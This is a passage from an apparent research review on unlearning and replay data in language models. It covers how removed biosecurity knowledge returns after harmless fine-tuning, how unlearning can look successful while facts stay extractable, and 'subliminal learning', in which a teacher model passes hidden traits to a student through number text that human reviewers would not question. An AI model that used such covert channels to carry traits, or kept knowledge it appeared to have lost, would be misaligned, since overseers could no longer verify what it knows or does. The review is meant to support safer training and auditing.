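Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set in effect defines what a model forgets. In one experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Their simpler dataset had retain questions about related subjects, but the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set. Five of the six unlearning methods left the model unable to identify the first letter that appears twice in "Challenger".

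A more detailed dataset added retain questions about the shuttle's earlier history, other uses of the word and unrelated facts asked in similar wording. Gradient difference, an unlearning method, raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. With the simpler data, it reduced accuracy on the retained test questions from 51.1% to 23.8%. With the more detailed data, accuracy fell only to 45.2%. Another method, NPO, scored slightly lower on these questions with the detailed data (39.8% instead of 40.8%) but removed far more of the target knowledge. The detailed dataset also had more kinds of forget question, so the retain set doesn't explain all of the improvement.

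*RA²* (2026) varied the number of distinct Wikipedia examples in the retain set from 25 to 500, while keeping the total number shown to the model, counting repeats, the same. MMLU scores ranged from 52.9% to 56.6%, and scores for knowledge near the removed topic ranged from 41.8% to 52.0%. Neither score fell steadily as the set shrank, and the model trained with the smallest set scored about ten points higher on nearby knowledge than the one trained with the largest. The particular examples may have mattered more than their number, or the differences may be chance variation between runs.

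A retained example is most at risk when it resembles the forgotten material. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves this for a simple linear model, where the extra loss grows with the square of the overlap between the retained and forgotten examples. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same tendency in language models, and its method replays the nearest examples more often. But choosing closer examples can also make retention worse. When the method in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) had a larger pool of candidates, it selected closer retain examples, but the model's performance on retained material collapsed.

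Unlearning can also damage knowledge of unrelated subjects. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) built 100 forget sets from Wikipedia passages on ten topics and tested models on all ten after each removal. In a follow-up test with multiple-choice questions, a Llama model's accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 points on other passages about the same topic and 2.9 points on different topics. The unlearning method in that test used no retain set, so these figures measure the damage without replay.

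Adding the damaged knowledge to the retain set may only move the damage. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for harmless questions that a model answered well before unlearning and badly afterwards. When they added these questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, new knowledge holes appeared elsewhere.

### Does removed knowledge come back?

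In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) further trained versions of Zephyr that had lost biosecurity knowledge through three methods, including RMU. The models regained nearly all of the lost score within 200 steps. For RMU and one other earlier method, training on Wikipedia text was enough to cause this recovery. The paper's own method resisted training on Wikipedia text better, but did not resist training on related documents.

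RMU replays Wikipedia text while it removes hazardous knowledge, but training on the same kind of text undid the removal once the unlearning objective was no longer applied. Anyone who replays general text to protect a model's ordinary skills could therefore restore a hazardous one by accident. The knowledge returned quickly, which also suggests that unlearning had hidden much of it without erasing it.

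*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise finds that harmless data containing none of the forgotten examples can restore them, and identifies sentence structure as an important cause. If so, a developer who screened replay data only by topic could miss the examples most likely to restore the knowledge.

Removed knowledge doesn't always return. Peleg and colleagues used their own method to remove four topics from a Llama model, one after another. After the fourth round, the model still revealed none of the target facts from the first three. But each topic had only 25 target facts, and each later round was itself an unlearning run with a carefully built retain set, so this was an easier test than ordinary fine-tuning.

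A developer who keeps control of the weights can also try to remove the knowledge again after further training. McKinney and colleagues did this by saving the change in weights that first removed the knowledge and adding it again after the training, which restored part of the effect. Nobody can enforce this step once the weights are public.

### Filtering hazardous text out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning hazardous biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two suspect terms from a keyword list, which was about 8% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in the final stage. In the final stage, a milder version kept flagged documents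 that a classifier classified as harmless.

The filtered models did much worse on hazardous biology, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the comparison could withstand. Training on Wikipedia text did not raise their hazardous knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

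The contrast with unlearning makes sense if later training mostly restores knowledge that is still in the weights. A model that never learned the hazardous material has little knowledge of it to restore, and should also generate little of it as replay data. But the filtered models could still use hazardous facts supplied in a prompt, and no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined such prompts with further training.

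*Deep Ignorance* shows that the selection of training text can determine whether a model has a hazardous capability. It tested what models learn, but not what they retain through replay. A developer who replayed an unfiltered substitute dataset could still teach a model trained on filtered data some of what the filter had removed.

### Can self-generated replay carry unwanted traits?

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal, had it write text such as lists of numbers, and removed any mention of the animal from that text. A "student" model trained on the text picked up the same preference.

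Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the original explanation of subliminal learning in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. It holds that if teacher and student start with the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs will, under suitable conditions, move the student's weights towards the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) offers a similar account based on small image classifiers, in which a shared start gives both networks a common internal coordinate system.

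Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared start is not necessary, although it helped a lot when students trained on numbers. They used models with 160 million weights and counted how many students ended with a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, 97% did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points, compared with 19% and 0.8 points when the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data. Students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage in a second set-up, where students wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token.

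Removing suspicious words from training data may not stop a student model from picking up its teacher's trait. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), students picked up the trait mostly from the 12% of tokens where two differently biased teachers made different predictions. Students trained only on those tokens picked up 1.17 times as much of the trait as students trained on all tokens, while students that skipped them picked up 0.14 times as much. These tokens were parts of numbers, which a person reading the data would have no reason to question. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more inclined towards related traits as well.

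Self-generated replay meets the shared-start condition because a frozen copy of the model being trained writes the replay text. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop flattering users, and replays text from the frozen copy to protect the model's other skills. Even if that text contained no flattery, training on it might push the model back towards flattering users. KL replay might have a stronger effect, because it trains the model to match the frozen copy's full set of probabilities.

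This is an inference, because the students in the experiments began without the trait and acquired it, whereas a model in replay already has the trait and is being trained out of it. Most of the traits were preferences for animals, and the students trained only on the teacher's signal, with no opposing task. If the effect carries over to replay, it could also help by preserving refusals that never appear in the replay text. Marek and colleagues could not have detected either effect in their test of a working assistant, because they measured forgetting only as an average over three general-knowledge tests.

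### Why a change might go unnoticed

An average score can hide a large loss in one subject. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a model that loses 20 points in one and nothing in the others sees its average fall by only 0.35 points. This is how Zephyr could lose much of its virology ability while its overall score fell by 1.5 points.

Many safety-relevant skills also go untested. Thede and colleagues compared 13 earlier studies of forgetting in language models. Two of the studies measured whether models became more or less willing to answer, and none measured faithfulness, which in CapTrack covers hallucination and truthfulness.

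Even a test on the right subject can lead a developer to believe that a model has lost knowledge it still has, if the test asks only direct questions. With the simpler *Challenger* dataset, RMU seemed to have worked, since direct questions recovered only 4% of the target facts. When Peleg and colleagues also reversed the questions or asked them indirectly, they recovered every fact with at least one wording.

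Searching for failures finds problems that fixed tests miss. Ko and colleagues trained a second language model to write harmless questions that a model that had undergone unlearning would answer badly, and kept the most successful ones. Up to 98.7% of these drew irrelevant or nonsensical answers. Many such questions exist, but ordinary users would encounter them far less often, because these were selected for causing failures.

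Outsiders seldom know which data a developer replayed during fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text out of pretraining data, but none had specified precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

### How many questions does a test need?

Suppose a model recognises 95% of fraudulent emails before further training and 90% afterwards. Its error rate has doubled, but a short test could easily miss the change. A standard formula gives the number of questions needed for each model:

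*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a test of two equally good models would give a false alarm 5% of the time. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real change of this size. With accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90, the formula gives

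*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 240 harmful requests in their main safety test. With that many questions per model, the chance of detecting this drop would be only about 55%.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent and that each model gets its own set. Ten rewordings of one question provide much less information than ten different questions. Fewer questions are usually needed if both models get the same ones. If 7% of answers changed from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 280 shared questions would be enough.

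Testing many skills again raises the number of questions needed. Across 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if no skill has changed. Dividing the 5% by 20 keeps that chance at about 5%, but each skill then needs about 820 questions per model.

### An audit of replay mixtures

To find out whether the choice of replay data caused a capability to be lost, an auditor has to train several copies of a model on the same new data with different replay mixtures. The mixtures should all be the same size. The experiment below would test calibration and the recognition of fraudulent emails.

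| Mixture | Calibration examples | Fraud examples | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Comparing A and C with B and D shows the effect of the calibration examples, and comparing A and B with C and D shows the effect of the fraud examples. The auditor also needs runs without replay, to check whether calibration declines without it. The auditor can conclude that the content of the replay set determines whether calibration survives only if it survives in A and C but declines in B and D. Each mixture needs several training runs with different random seeds, because testing more questions can't show how much the results vary between runs.

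The tests should also cover skills that appear in none of the mixtures, both protective and hazardous. Su and colleagues trained a program to predict collateral damage from unlearning, using features of the texts such as how similar the forgotten and tested passages were. For one Llama model and unlearning method, it explained 82% of the variation in damage on topics not seen in training. An auditor could use a similar program to rank skills by risk and choose some of those to test, though someone would first have to show that it works for ordinary fine-tuning. The tests would still need a random selection of unrelated skills, since some damage reaches distant subjects.

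The auditor should test each skill with questions in several wordings, report a separate score for each skill, and count the answers that changed in each direction. For hazardous knowledge, the auditor can use proxy questions like those in WMDP instead of writing dangerous ones. The auditor should then fine-tune each copy of the model on harmless data and repeat the tests, because a capability that seems lost may return.

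Only someone with the original model, the new training data and the replay set can run the whole audit. An outsider who has only the finished model can find that a skill is missing, but can't tell whether a different replay set would have preserved it.
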